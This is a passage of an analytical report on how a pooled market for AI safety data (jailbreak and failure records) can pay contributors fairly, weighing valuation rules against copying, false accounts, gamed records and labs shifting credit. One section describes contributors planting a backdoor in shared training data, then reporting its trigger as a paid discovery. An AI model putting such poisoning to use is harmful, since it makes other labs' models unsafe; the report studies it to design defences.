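| Robust Shapley | $20, $20, $33.33 | $26.67 | $20, $10, $33.33 | $36.67 |
| Banzhaf | $30, $30, $40 | $0 | $30, $15, $40 | $15 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | $30, $30, $40 | $0 | $35.29, $17.65, $47.06 | $0 |

The raw Banzhaf value looks best of these, since it pays out the full $100 when nobody cheats. But rescaling it makes copying profitable again. A gets about $35.30 instead of $30, and would still get $32.14 with two copies. A would end up worse off than if it had been honest only if it added a third copy. An operator that wants to use the Banzhaf value to deter copying must be willing to leave money unspent.

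Copying to hurt a rival also costs less under the Banzhaf value than under the similarity penalty. A's first copy costs A nothing and takes $15 from B. Falconer and colleagues call rules like this only "weakly" robust. They want a stricter standard under which a seller's copies don't change its own reward, which they argue also protects others from spiteful copying. They meet this standard in a market for forecasts, where each seller supplies one input, such as a wind farm's output an hour earlier. A regression gives a noisy copy of an input a weight of about zero, so a rule that pays only for an input's direct effect on the forecast pays nothing for the copy. This solution doesn't carry over directly to a safety pool, because contributors supply training examples and a trained model has no separate weight for each example.

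Han and colleagues tested their results on one forest dataset and two image datasets, with three to five honest sellers and one copier. The copier's share of the payments rose under the Shapley value in every test, while the Banzhaf and Robust Shapley values withstood the copying. They plotted shares of the total payout and wrote that this preserves the trend in the actual payments, but it doesn't always. In the three-contributor example, A's first copy leaves its Banzhaf payment at $30 but raises its share from 30 to 35 per cent.

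They also considered slightly altered copies. If an altered copy is as useful to everyone else as the original, and adds at most ε to a group that already contains another version, then k altered copies earn at most (k + 1)ε more than k exact ones. For example, if a paraphrase of A's records adds at most 50 cents to a group with the originals, one paraphrased copy can earn A at most $1 more than an exact copy. Unlike the similarity penalty, this protection doesn't require the operator to recognise the paraphrase.

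All of these results depend on overlapping data. When data is complementary, copying can reduce the copier's total payment, even under the plain Shapley value. In the earlier example, the attacks and harmless requests are worth $100 together and nothing apart, so each contributor gets $50. If the contributor with the attacks submitted a copy from a second account, its two accounts would get a total of $33.33, and the other contributor would get $66.67.

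### Charging every account a fee

Ohrimenko and colleagues make copying expensive. In their market, every party supplies data, receives a model, and pays for the model's improvement over what it could have trained alone, so a party that submits copied data through a second account is charged for that account too. The market then divides the money among the parties, using a Shapley value that counts both the quality of the shared model and how much each party gains from it.

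The test used pictures of handwritten digits, and the task was to recognise 0, 2 and 8. An honest party had pictures of 0 and 8. A second party had pictures of 2 and 8, which it also submitted under up to four more names. When the value function was the model's accuracy, the second party's combined Shapley value grew with each extra name while the honest party's shrank. Under the new rule, the two values stayed equal.

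Suppose A, B and C are all user labs, and full coverage is worth $100 to each. A and B already cover the common family, so each pays $40 for the improvement, while C pays $60. The rule returns $35 each to A and B, and $70 to C. A therefore pays $5 net for an improvement worth $40. If A opens a second account, it pays another $40 but gets back only about $58 across both accounts, so its net bill rises to about $22. B's net bill also rises, from $5 to about $11, although B has done nothing.

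The theoretical proof is less reassuring than the experiment. It assumes that datasets are complementary, meaning each adds more as others join, and in that case the plain Shapley value already discourages copying. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that this assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and their test with overlapping pictures of the digit 8 supports that claim.

A further assumption is that copies don't change the trained model. In another test, ten parties each supplied 1,000 pictures of one digit, and one of them added up to 50 copies. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, but copying the pictures of 4 made the model slightly less accurate on 0. If safety training behaves the same way, thousands of copies of one jailbreak could make a model a little worse at resisting others. An operator would then have reason to remove copies from the training data even if they didn't affect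 anyone's pay.

The main drawback is that every seller also has to be a buyer. That could work for the six labs in the Forum's exchange, but not for independent researchers, who have no model of their own to protect.

### Paying for variety

Xu, Wu and colleagues avoid the need for a test altogether. *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) values data by its variety. Each record becomes a row of numbers in a table X, and the value of the table is its "volume":

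$$\text{Vol}(X)=\sqrt{\det(X^{\top}X)}$$

The volume is larger when the records point in many different directions. On its own, this measure is easy to inflate. Suppose each record is a pair of numbers, (1, 0) for the common family and (0, 1) for the rare failure. The pool's volume is then the square root of 9,990 × 10, or about 316. If A submits all its records again, the volume rises to about 436, although the pool is no more varied.

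The solution is to divide the space of possible records into small cubes and replace all the records in each cube with their average. In the simplest version, the common family counts as one record and the rare failure as another, however many copies there are. This discards information about how common each kind of record is, so the researchers also offer a version that gives a little extra credit for more records in the same cube. With their suggested settings, unlimited copying can't raise a dataset's value by more than about 10 per cent.

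The width of the cubes raises the same problem as the cut-off for duplicates in AdvBench. Narrow cubes let paraphrases through, while wide cubes catch them but also merge different failures, and can lower the value of an honest contributor's records if many of them are similar. The measure also ignores labels, so an attack counts the same whether the record pairs it with a good refusal or a harmful answer.

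More variety doesn't reliably make a better model, either. In simulations with pairs of randomly drawn datasets, the one with the larger volume gave the lower prediction error in more than half of the trials, so volume is a weak guide for setting payments. The method favours unusual data, which should help C, but it would favour strange and useless prompts just as much. The researchers exclude outliers from their analysis because outliers don't represent the true distribution of the data, but a rare failure could easily look like an outlier.

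### When the second report is honest

Suppose a fourth contributor, D, independently finds the same rare failure as C. Under the Shapley or Banzhaf value, C and D get $20 each. Under the similarity penalty they get only $10 each, and under leave-one-out they get nothing. A rule strict enough to stop copying can therefore take most or all of the reward from two people who did what the pool was meant to encourage.

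There seem to be no published figures on how often the same jailbreak is reported more than once. Even for ordinary software, research on the question is sparse, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers. It cites earlier estimates that between 1 and 9 per cent of security flaws are independently rediscovered, and a later estimate that the true rate is higher. *Rediscovery Datasets* (2017) collected duplicate reports of software defects in general and found that people sometimes reported a defect again years after the first report.

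A 9 per cent chance of a second finder would hardly discourage C. Its expected Shapley payment would be $38.20 instead of $40, or $37.30 with the similarity penalty. At 50 per cent, the expected payment would be $30, or $25 with the penalty.

AI models may be making duplicates more common. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts each at finding six known software bugs. The best, GPT-5.5, found three of the six for a total of about $61. Newer models are probably better at this, and if several contributors search for jailbreaks with the same model, they may well find the same ones.

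The study also shows how hard it is to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw. A report counted only if it identified the right location, cause, trigger and likely impact. Two of the bugs were in the same file, and keyword matching couldn't reliably tell them apart, so the researchers judged the reports by hand. An operator would probably have to judge reports of valuable failures by hand too, since a jailbreak has no single faulty line of code to compare.

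The case against paying D is that its records add little to what a lab can train on. Money spent on them can't go towards looking for new failures, and the operator may be unable to tell whether D copied C. Bug bounties commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw.

But D's report does provide information. It helps confirm that the failure is real, although the operator could check a reliable jailbreak more easily by running the prompt itself. More importantly, it suggests that attackers could find the failure too, which could make the failure worth more if the pool pays by expected harm. In the earlier calculation, C's $40 assumed a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $4 million incident. If the operator concluded from D's report that the chance was 10 per cent, the rare failure's share of the $100 would rise to about $87. C and D would get $43.48 each, more than C would have received alone.

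Overlap between honest searches can also help estimate how many failures remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 failures and another finds 30, with six in common. The second team found 30 per cent of the first team's failures. If it also found 30 per cent of all the failures that exist, there are 100 in total, and 56 are still undiscovered. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Here the estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy failures.

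Fairness is another argument for paying D. In a confidential pool, D can't check before paying for the search whether somebody has already reported the failure. If D gets nothing, it bears the whole cost of a secrecy rule that benefits everyone else.

Rewarding confirmation, however, gives contributors a new reason to fake it. Under the plain Shapley value, C gains nothing by copying its own records. But if a second report raises the estimated danger, C could open another account, pose as D and collect the full $87. Fake confirmations would also distort the estimate of how many failures are left to find. If the second team in the example copied ten more of the first team's failures, the estimated total would be 50 instead of 100, and the pool would appear to contain most of them.

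So the operator would need evidence about the search as well as the result. It could ask for dated transcripts that include the failed attempts, and pay a small fixed fee for a convincing confirmation instead of a share of the failure's value. A copier could still fabricate the transcripts, but it would earn perhaps a few dollars instead of half of C's $40.

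## Can contributors raise their pay with false accounts or altered data?

Contributors could profit from extra accounts even if the pool removed every duplicate, because a contributor can divide its data among several accounts so that no record appears twice. It can also alter its records to score better than they deserve, or choose what to report and when. Verifying identities would largely stop the false accounts, but companies known to everyone in the pool could still use most of the other methods.

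### Dividing data that is needed together

In the earlier example of complementary data, a classifier worth $100 needs attacks from one contributor, E, and harmless requests from another, F. Whichever joins last adds the whole $100, so each gets $50.

Suppose E now sends its English attacks from one account and its French attacks from another, and the classifier is usable only with both. Each of the three accounts now joins last in a third of the orders, so E's two accounts collect $66.67 in total and F's pay falls to $33.33, although the lab has the same data as before. Copying all the attacks to a second account would have cut E's total to $33.33, so an operator that looked only for copies would miss the split that raised E's pay.

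*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a case like this to prove that no payment rule can both give every reported account its exact Shapley value and make every possible split unprofitable. One example is enough to prove this, because an operator who pays Shapley values must give E half of the total before the split and two-thirds after it, so E profits from splitting.

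The theorem's first condition already determines every payment, so the theorem rules out only plain Shapley payments to accounts that anyone can open. Other payment rules remain possible, as do Shapley payments to verified owners.

If n contributors are all needed and one of them splits into k accounts, its manipulation gain under the Shapley value is

$$G=\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

With six labs and three accounts, that is 2.25. Here is what happens in the two-contributor case as E opens more accounts, each with a part of the data that the classifier needs:

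| E's accounts | E's total, Shapley | F, Shapley | E's total, Banzhaf | Unpaid, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $0 |
| 2 | $66.67 | $33.33 | $50.00 | $25.00 |
| 3 | $75.00 | $25.00 | $37.50 | $50.00 |
| 4 | $80.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 | $68.75 |

As with copying, the Banzhaf value removes the incentive to split in this case, but only until the operator scales the payments up to total $100. All the accounts then get equal shares again, and E again receives $66.67 with two accounts.

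Charging for accounts would also help, because each new account brings in less than the one before. E's second account adds $16.67, its third $8.33 and its fourth $5. A fee of $10 per extra account would stop E at two accounts, and $17 would stop it from splitting at all. But the fee has to rise with the classifier's value. If the classifier were worth $1 million, preventing splitting would take a fee of about $167,000, which no independent researcher would pay.

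Splitting records between accounts can also raise pay when data overlap. In the three-contributor example, A could put 4,500 of its records in each of two accounts. Either half covers the common family, so A's pay rises from $30 to $40, the same as if it had copied all its records. C gains nothing by splitting or copying its ten records.

### Grouping records before paying

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to stop treating accounts as the players. It has five steps:

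1. Compare the records and link any that appear to be the same thing. The evidence might be identical text, high similarity, a shared source, or signs that two accounts have one owner.
2. Put linked records in the same group. If the first record links to the second and the second to the third, all three go together, even if the first and third look different.
3. Reduce each group to a standard set of training examples, for instance by dropping duplicates, so that copies carry no extra weight.
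4. Calculate the Shapley value with the groups as players.
5. Divide each group's pay among the accounts that have records in it.

In the three-contributor example, suppose A copies its records to a second account. If the operator links the copies to the originals but keeps B's records separate, there are three groups, worth $30, $30 and $40. A's two accounts share one $30 payment, so A earns nothing extra from the copy.

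The operator might also link B's records to A's, since they document the same family. The common group then gets $60, and the fifth step determines how much of it A and B each receive. If the operator divides the money equally among the three accounts, A gets $40 and B gets $20, so copying is as profitable as it was without the remedy. Dividing by the number of distinct records would remove the gain from copying, but A would get $54.05 and B $5.95 even when both are honest. The operator could also divide the money by owner, but only if it knows who owns each account.

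Burnat and Davidson prove that the gain is zero if the manipulation leaves the groups and their standard examples unchanged and an owner's share of each group doesn't depend on how many accounts the owner has. Otherwise, if the operator can match the contributor's old groups to new ones, the gain is at most the sum of the extra share the contributor gets in the fifth step, the value of any records that end up in new groups, the change in value of the contributor's original groups, and an allowance for estimation error.

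The method was tested on an artificial classification task with eight data providers, 60 examples per provider and 50 random seeds. One provider cheated, and the test compared its total pay with what it would have earned by submitting honestly. The last column of the table shows the results when the operator knows who really owns each account.

| Manipulation | Shapley by account | Banzhaf by account | Grouped by similarity | Grouped by true owner |
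|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies across accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies across accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Three-way split, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping by similarity eliminates the gain from copying but not the gain from splitting, because the three accounts have no records in common. Removing the gain from splitting requires knowing who owns the accounts. Source labels help only if they identify the provider behind each record.

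### When the groups are wrong

Linking too many records can be worse than having no defence. Burnat and Davidson tested this by adding random mistakes to perfect groups. When they removed 40 per cent of the correct links, the gain from near-copies rose only from 0.96 to 1.13. When they linked 10 per cent of the pairs that belonged to different providers, the gain rose to 1.43. It reached 1.89 at 20 per cent and 2.46 at 40 per cent, compared with 1.71 under the plain Shapley value with no defence.

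Wrong links help the cheater because these tests divided each group's pay equally among accounts. An honest provider grouped with two of the cheater's accounts loses two-thirds of the group's pay to them. Dividing pay by distinct records lowered the cheater's gain from 1.80 to 1.38 in a separate run at the 20 per cent error rate.

The right similarity cut-off also varies with the kind of data. On a set of photographs, cut-offs of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. On news articles, cut-offs of 0.90 and below worked, while 0.95 and above left a gain of 1.78. Burnat and Davidson found a way to predict the usable range from the data, and it worked on a set of images they had set aside to test it. They predicted that cut-offs of 0.78 and above would work, and the gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and almost exactly 1 from 0.80 upward.

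Nobody seems to have measured this range for jailbreaks, and it may not exist. The method works only if copies are more alike than honest records from different contributors. Attack prompts often reuse the same templates, as the many near-copies in AdvBench show. If two honest labs' records are as similar as a record and its paraphrase, any cut-off will either miss paraphrases or merge the labs' records.

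### Adding up the values of single records

Lee and colleagues call their rule of adding up the values of single records the Faithful Group Shapley Value. Dividing the records among accounts can't change that sum, so in the three-contributor example A would get $54.05 whether A used one account or 50.

Lee and colleagues call the problem that the faithful value solves a "shell company attack". They prove that when contributors are the players, splitting raises a contributor's expected pay if extra data brings diminishing returns that also level off gradually, a common pattern in machine learning. To test the attack on royalties for an image generator, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands and divided the credit for new logos among the brands. When they split the Google and Sprite images into two accounts each, both brands' shares rose. The two even got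 more credit than Vodafone for images generated from requests for a Vodafone logo. Under the faithful value, the shares stayed stable.

This rule has the opposite weakness to grouping. It stops splits but not copies, so A could raise its pay by submitting more records of the same family. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining the two methods by grouping the records, calculating a value for each group, and adding up the values for each owner. This works when every group has a single owner, but if A's and B's records fall in one group, the operator still has to decide how to divide that group's pay.

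Contributors also have some control over what counts as a record. If E's attacks are one long transcript and F's harmless requests are another, each is worth $50. If E cuts its transcript into two parts and the classifier needs both, E's two records are together worth $66.67, even though both come from the same account. So an operator that pays by record needs to define a record in a way that contributors can't manipulate, such as counting all the attempts that exploit one failure as a single record.

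### Sending different data for different calculations

A contributor with only one account can still manipulate its pay if it keeps its data on its own computers. In such arrangements, contributors train a model together, then help retrain it on various subsets of the data so that the operator can calculate Shapley values. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a contributor could use different data in each retraining.

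A contributor can easily work out from the Shapley formula when to supply spoiled data. When the operator values blocks of data separately and adds up the results, a contributor gains from a high score on any subset in which its share of the data is larger than its share of the whole, and loses from a high score where its share is smaller. It can therefore supply its best data in the first case and spoiled data in the second. The finished model doesn't suffer, because the contributors have already trained it.

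Zheng and colleagues tested such manipulation in 90 runs with three contributors. They used datasets on apartment rentals, bank marketing and health, each with a different training arrangement. The attacker's average Shapley value rose by 106, 139 and 210 per cent. The Banzhaf value, which resists copying, rose by a larger percentage than the Shapley value in two of the three arrangements.

The proposed solution, Truth-Shapley, first calculates each contributor's pay using only combinations of complete datasets, then divides that pay among the contributor's own blocks of data. Results for partial datasets can change how the pay is divided among those blocks, but not the contributor's total. In the experiments, the attacker gained nothing. The proof assumes that each contributor believes its real dataset would produce the best model, whatever the others submit.

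The faithful value adds up the values of single records, and Zheng and colleagues' attack inflated this kind of total. Truth-Shapley instead treats whole contributors as the players, which makes it profitable to open more accounts. An operator that holds one fixed copy of every submission doesn't have to worry about overvaluation, so it can pay by record. If the labs keep their most dangerous records to themselves, Truth-Shapley is safer, but the operator has to know who owns each account.

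### Altering records to look more influential

Holding a fixed copy doesn't protect an operator from records that a contributor altered before submitting them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a developer that retrains its model as new data comes in. For every test result, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 most influential training examples. One contributor slightly alters real examples so that they appear in this top 100 more often.

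In the first of two tested approaches, the contributor trains imitations of the developer's model and adjusts its data until the imitations give that data high influence scores. In the second, the contributor only needs to query the developer's model. It changes each example until the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, because attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores.

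In the image tests, the attacker supplied 100 of 11,000 training examples. Barely visible changes to those images raised its share of the payments to between 1.85 and 6.44 times the honest level, depending on the approach, the model and the dataset. In a test on Shakespeare's text, 20 altered passages out of 6,274 earned 2.63 times as much as the originals. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the attacker's share with the simpler images, but raised it by about a third with colour photographs.

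This bias towards unusual examples is a particular problem for a pool that wants rare failures. C's ten records should get high scores because they are unlike everything else, but a common jailbreak that A had altered to look strange would also get a high score. An operator could check whether the altered version shows a different weakness by training a model on A's other records and testing whether the altered jailbreak still works on it.

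Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, manipulated the training process itself. Ten participants trained a shared image classifier, each on its own data, and sent in updates to the model. Each had about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The participant with the lowest contribution score added a few artificial images of classes it lacked. In each round, it adjusted these images so that its update matched the direction the model was already moving.

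The attacker's share of the scores rose from 5.5 to 16.8 per cent with one model and a set of colour photographs, moving it from tenth place to second. These scores are rescaled, so pay would not necessarily triple. The attacker finished between second and seventh across all nine combinations of model and dataset. A standard defence, which discards updates that differ from the rest, identified the attacker at most 2 per cent of the time, whereas picking a participant at random would have succeeded 10 per cent of the time. Participants that already ranked near the top gained little.

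It's debatable whether all of this is cheating. The artificial images filled real gaps in the attacker's data and sometimes made the final model more accurate. Accuracy rose from 70 to 77 per cent in one case and fell from 64 to 60 in another. A contributor that used a language model to write records for harm categories it had never tested would be in a similar position. If those records make other labs' models safer, the contributor deserves some payment. The operator would have a problem if the contributor's score tripled while the models stayed about the same, since most of the increase would then come out of other contributors' pay.

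### Writing records for the test

Contributors can exploit a test they have already seen without understanding attribution methods. Suppose the operator scores models on 500 known prompts. A contributor could submit light rewrites of those prompts, and any model trained on them would do well on the test without becoming much harder to attack. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) lists such gaming as an open problem for any data market that pays by a fixed measure.

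Keeping the test secret is the obvious defence, and *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* gives conditions under which it works. The operator scores each group's data D by how much more probable it makes the answers in a hidden test T:

$$v(D)=\log p(T\mid D)-\log p(T)$$

A contributor that doesn't know T does best, on average, by submitting what it really knows. Copying data, for example, makes the model overconfident, which lowers the score when the model is wrong. The paper proves that honesty also maximises a contributor's expected Shapley payment, provided the others are honest and everyone agrees on the statistical model. It assumes each source can submit only one dataset, so it offers no protection against false accounts.

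The proof covers Bayesian models, which calculate probabilities explicitly, and might not extend to a language model scored on its percentage of correct answers. A contributor could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, without changing the model's test answers.

Keeping the test secret also conflicts with letting contributors check how the operator sets their pay. As a compromise, the operator could write the test in advance, publish a digital fingerprint of it, and release the full test after paying. Contributors could then confirm that the operator hadn't changed the test to favour anyone. But the operator would need a new test for every round. If the operator paid for small batches separately, contributors could also learn what the hidden test contained by seeing which batches earned money.

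### Manufacturing failures

Paying for examples of model failures gives contributors a reason to create them. A contributor could train a model to misbehave and submit the transcripts as if they came from a normal one. A lab could be slower to fix weaknesses in its own model if it could sell reports of them. There seem to be no published measurements of how often this would happen in a safety pool.

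Paying for improvement in other labs' models would deal with much of this. Records of a failure that occurs only in the contributor's own model don't make any other lab's model safer, so their Shapley value is zero. The operator could also rerun each prompt on unmodified public models before accepting it.

Neither check would catch a failure that a contributor had planted in the pool. The contributor could submit records with a backdoor, wait for several labs to train on them, and then report the trigger as a discovery. The failure would be real and would affect many models, so the report would count as valuable under both checks. Researchers already use attribution to trace unsafe behaviour to training data, and an operator might be able to use it to check whether the reporter's earlier records had caused each reported failure. If they had, the contributor should get nothing for the report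 and should probably lose its earlier pay too.

Contributors lose money when they submit simple bad data. When a cheating provider in Burnat and Davidson's study submitted wrong labels, its Shapley payment fell to 57 per cent of the honest level. This loss deters someone who only wants the payment, but not someone who profits elsewhere from damaging the pool.

### Waiting for a better price

A contributor with a real failure to report might delay reporting it to get a higher payment. In the earlier expected-harm example, C's payment rises from $40 to about $87 when the operator's estimate of the yearly chance of an incident rises tenfold. C could wait for a near miss somewhere to raise the estimate, and every lab would remain exposed in the meantime.

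The main risk for C in waiting is that someone else reports the failure first. How much C would then lose depends on how the pool treats second finders. Suppose C is sure that the price will rise to $87. If the pool pays only the first finder, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of someone else reporting first is below 54 per cent. If all finders share the payment equally, C would get at least $43.48 even if another finder reported first, so waiting would always pay more than reporting now. There are good reasons to reward a second honest finder, but equal shares would reduce the loss a contributor risks by delaying a report.

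The operator could remove most of the incentive to wait by paying early reporters more when the estimate rises. C would then get its $40 now and the other $47 or so after the near miss, and would gain nothing by waiting. The operator would have to keep money in reserve for these increases. It would also have to pay them even if the labs had already fixed the problem, when the report may look less valuable than it did on arrival.

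### Rivals with a reason to send poor data

The companies most likely to share a pool also compete with one another. A lab might submit records that train rivals' models to refuse too many harmless requests, or records that pair attacks with badly written responses, and keep the good versions for itself.

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models this problem in a simple setting. Several players each have some data and want to estimate the same average. They send their estimates to a server, which combines them and sends back the result. Each player benefits when its own final estimate is accurate and when its rivals' estimates are wrong. A player can add random noise to what it sends, then subtract its own noise from the combined result, so the noise harms only the others.

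With these rewards, there is no stable outcome in which every player limits its noise. As long as anyone relies on the shared result, a rival can gain by making its contribution less informative. Dorner and colleagues' solution is to charge each player in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average message, then divide the money among the other players:

$$p_i = K\,\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{K}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2$$

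Here m is a player's message, N is the number of players and K sets the size of the penalty. If K is large enough, a player does best by being honest when everyone else is honest, and honest players pay nothing on average. With six players, K has to be above 1/24, measured in the same units as the players' rewards.

The researchers also simulated training on handwritten characters and on Twitter posts, with a third of the participants adding noise. When the penalty was large enough, those participants did best by adding almost none.

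This penalty would work poorly for rare failures because it punishes anyone who differs from the average. Suppose each contributor sends (1, 0) to report the common family or (0, 1) to report the rare failure. A and B send (1, 0), and C sends (0, 1). With K = $30, C would have to pay $20 and A and B would receive $10 each, even though only C had found something new.

The method would be more useful for facts that several labs can measure independently. The operator could ask three labs to run C's prompts on the same model and report how often the prompts work, then charge any lab whose figure is far from the others. That would discourage rivals from understating C's finding, and C could still submit something unusual without being charged for it.

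Dorner and colleagues also proposed a version without money, in which the server sends less accurate results to players whose messages look suspicious. They later added a missing condition, after an attempt to check the proofs with the help of a language model exposed an error. The condition is needed because a player that ignores the shared result isn't hurt by a worse one, so it can add unlimited noise to its messages. Excluding a dishonest lab from a safety pool would likewise be a weak threat if the lab has good red-teamers of its own and mainly wants to hold rivals back.

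### How far verified identity would help

As with copying, the operator of a pool of six known companies could combine each company's accounts with those of its subsidiaries and contractors before calculating ordinary Shapley values. This would be close to the tests in which Burnat and Davidson knew each account's true owner, where splitting data between accounts brought no gain. A lab could still have a friendly start-up submit half of the lab's data, but the deal would leave evidence and depend on the start-up keeping quiet.

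Verifying identity does much less to prevent contributors from manipulating the records. A known lab can tailor records to the test, delay a report or send poor data just as an anonymous researcher can, and it has more to gain from weakening a competitor. Verification mainly makes this behavior easier to punish, because the operator can demand search logs, audit a sample of submissions and recover payments. It can do none of this with an account that disappears after being paid.

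False accounts are harder to prevent when anyone can submit data. Burnat and Davidson cite Douceur's 2002 argument that an open system can't stop people from creating multiple identities unless a trusted authority checks them or each identity uses up something scarce. An operator could require a verified bank account before paying, but this would put off some researchers who use pseudonyms for legal or personal reasons, and two friends with real accounts could still divide one dataset between them.

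A mixed pool could limit the damage by counting all outside researchers as one contributor in the main calculation, then dividing their pay in a second step. Truth-Shapley treats a contributor's own blocks this way. Suppose A is a verified lab, and B and C are outsiders. A gets $30 and the outsiders get $70, which the second step divides into $30 for B and $40 for C, the same as before. If B opens a second account with a copy of its data, its two accounts still get $30 in total. Under the ordinary Shapley value, they would get $40, with the extra $10 coming from A.

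This protection would make honest outsiders earn less when many of them find the same thing. If A and ten outsiders all covered the common family, the ordinary Shapley value would give each of the 11 contributors $5.45. The two-step method would give A $30 and each outsider $3.

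## Can the labs that use the data lower what they owe?

User labs have as much reason to manipulate payments as contributors do, and they are better able to do it. A user lab decides which records to train on, how to train and when to stop. It also knows what it did with each record, while the operator mostly has to rely on what the lab reports.

If a lab's bill depends on how much it benefits, the simplest way to lower the bill is to report a smaller benefit. Suppose contributor A is also the only user lab in the three-contributor example. It pays $100 and gets $30 back for its own data, so its net cost is $70. If A reports that covering the rare failure is worth 20 instead of 40, its bill falls to $80, its net cost falls to $50, and C receives $20 less.

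A fixed budget would remove this gain for a lab that only uses data, but not for A. If the operator divides $100 in the ratio 60 to 20, A and B get $37.50 each and C gets $25, so A still saves $7.50. Wührl and colleagues describe a similar conflict among writers who use language models, since they may prefer to use other people's work for free while getting paid for their own.

An operator could measure influence itself instead of asking the lab. But the lab would still control the training that determines the measurement.

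### Training that moves credit elsewhere

Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested in *FU-AUTHOR* whether a developer could keep using authors' books while paying the authors less. Their payment system has four parties. Authors own the books, the developer trains a model on them and runs it, and users receive the text it generates. An independent attributor, who has the operator's role, works out which training examples influenced that text and sets the payments.

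The attributor has unusually good access. It holds authentic copies of the data and examines the same model the developer gives to users. It also chooses the attribution method, which the developer can't see or query.

Some of the training data costs the developer nothing, either because it is out of copyright or because the developer already owns it. At each sampled point in a generated text, the attributor ranks every training example by its influence and pays the top k examples equally. The authors' share of each dollar is

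$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{a_j}{k}$$

where T is the number of sampled points and a is how many of the top k examples at a given point come from the authors' books. If 720 of the top 1,000 do, the authors get 72 cents and the developer keeps 28. The free books thus play the same part as a user lab's own records in a shared pool.

The attributor used TRAK and LoGra, which tend to give low scores to examples the model has learned well, because those examples have small gradients. So if the developer fine-tunes the model further on the authors' books, those books should drop in the ranking. The developer can also "unlearn" the free books, which means training in reverse so that the model predicts them less well. Their gradients then grow, and they rise in the ranking.

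Keating and colleagues tried this on NanoGPT, a very small language model with about 11 million parameters that predicts text one character at a time. They trained it on 20 popular out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg, treating 15 as paid and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. The model continued 200 passages, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, the attributor ranked the training examples, and the top 1,000 earned payment. GPT-4o labeled each continuation with the one of the 20 books it sounded like.

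| Extra training | Next-token accuracy on authors' books | Judge picks the right book | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.674 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on authors' books | 0.605 | 0.824 | $0.65 | $0.67 |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning of free books | 0.580 | 0.792 | $0.47 | $0.61 |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | 0.484 | 0.821 | $0.26 | $0.60 |

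Some authors lost far more than the average. With stronger unlearning, the worst-hit author's payment under TRAK fell from 13 cents to about 1 cent. A developer can also target one author. In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model on only the *Star Wars* script and *Romeo and Juliet*, then shifted credit to Shakespeare. George Lucas's share for a passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 cents to 10 cents. A user lab could reduce a competing contributor's payment in the same way.

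### Would this work on safety data?

The drop to $0.26 is less alarming because the developer damaged its model to achieve it. Accuracy on the authors' books fell from 0.681 to 0.484, and a lab is unlikely to do that to a frontier model to save on a pool fee. Fine-tuning alone saved only 7 cents on the dollar under TRAK and 5 cents under LoGra, and it also reduced accuracy. Keating and colleagues suspect overfitting, where a model learns its training text too closely and does worse on new text.

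Their claim that the developer got more out of the authors' books therefore rests on the judge. But a judge would also find it easier to recognise a model that had started to memorise passages. The starting share of $0.72 is also a weak check on the attribution, because the developer had to pay for three-quarters of the books and the prompts came evenly from all 20. Both a perfect attribution method and a random one would have given the authors about $0.75.

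The paper says that not every attribution-based payment scheme for language models is "incentive-incompatible", although its title applies the term to them in general. It covers two attribution methods, one tiny model and English literary texts. The researchers plan to test models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. LoGra was much harder to manipulate than TRAK, so an operator may be able to reduce manipulation by choosing a more resistant method.

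The smaller result is more worrying for a safety pool because a lab could cause it unintentionally. A lab has good reason to continue safety training until the model refuses reliably. By then the model has learned the pool's records well, so their gradients are small. A method like TRAK may then give them little credit, and C could earn less because its records worked. A lab might also unlearn weapons chemistry for sound safety reasons and shift credit towards the chemistry texts as a side effect. Nobody seems to have measured either effect with jailbreaks and refusals.

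An operator could calculate the scores at several stages of training, or divide each gradient by its length so that only its direction counts. Keating and colleagues leave defences to future work, so it isn't clear how well either would work. Retraining without C's records would be more reliable, because it measures how the model behaves, and extra fine-tuning on those records couldn't hide their effect. But like other retraining tests, this is realistic only for small models.

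Changing the payment rule might do more than improving the attribution method. The developer gains in this study because it keeps the money credited to free data. If the attributor ranked only the authors' books and always paid out the full dollar, moving credit to the free books would save nothing. But the lab would then owe the same amount whether the pool's data was essential or nearly useless.

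### Uses that leave no trace in the model

Attribution methods divide credit only among listed data, so the lab can also pay less by leaving a record off the list. This could happen with the synthetic data that the Frontier Model Forum's rules allow. If a lab trains only on variations of C's ten transcripts, removing the transcripts and retraining changes nothing, so C gets nothing. To find C's real contribution, the operator would have to remove the variations too. The rare failure would then come back, and C would get its $40.

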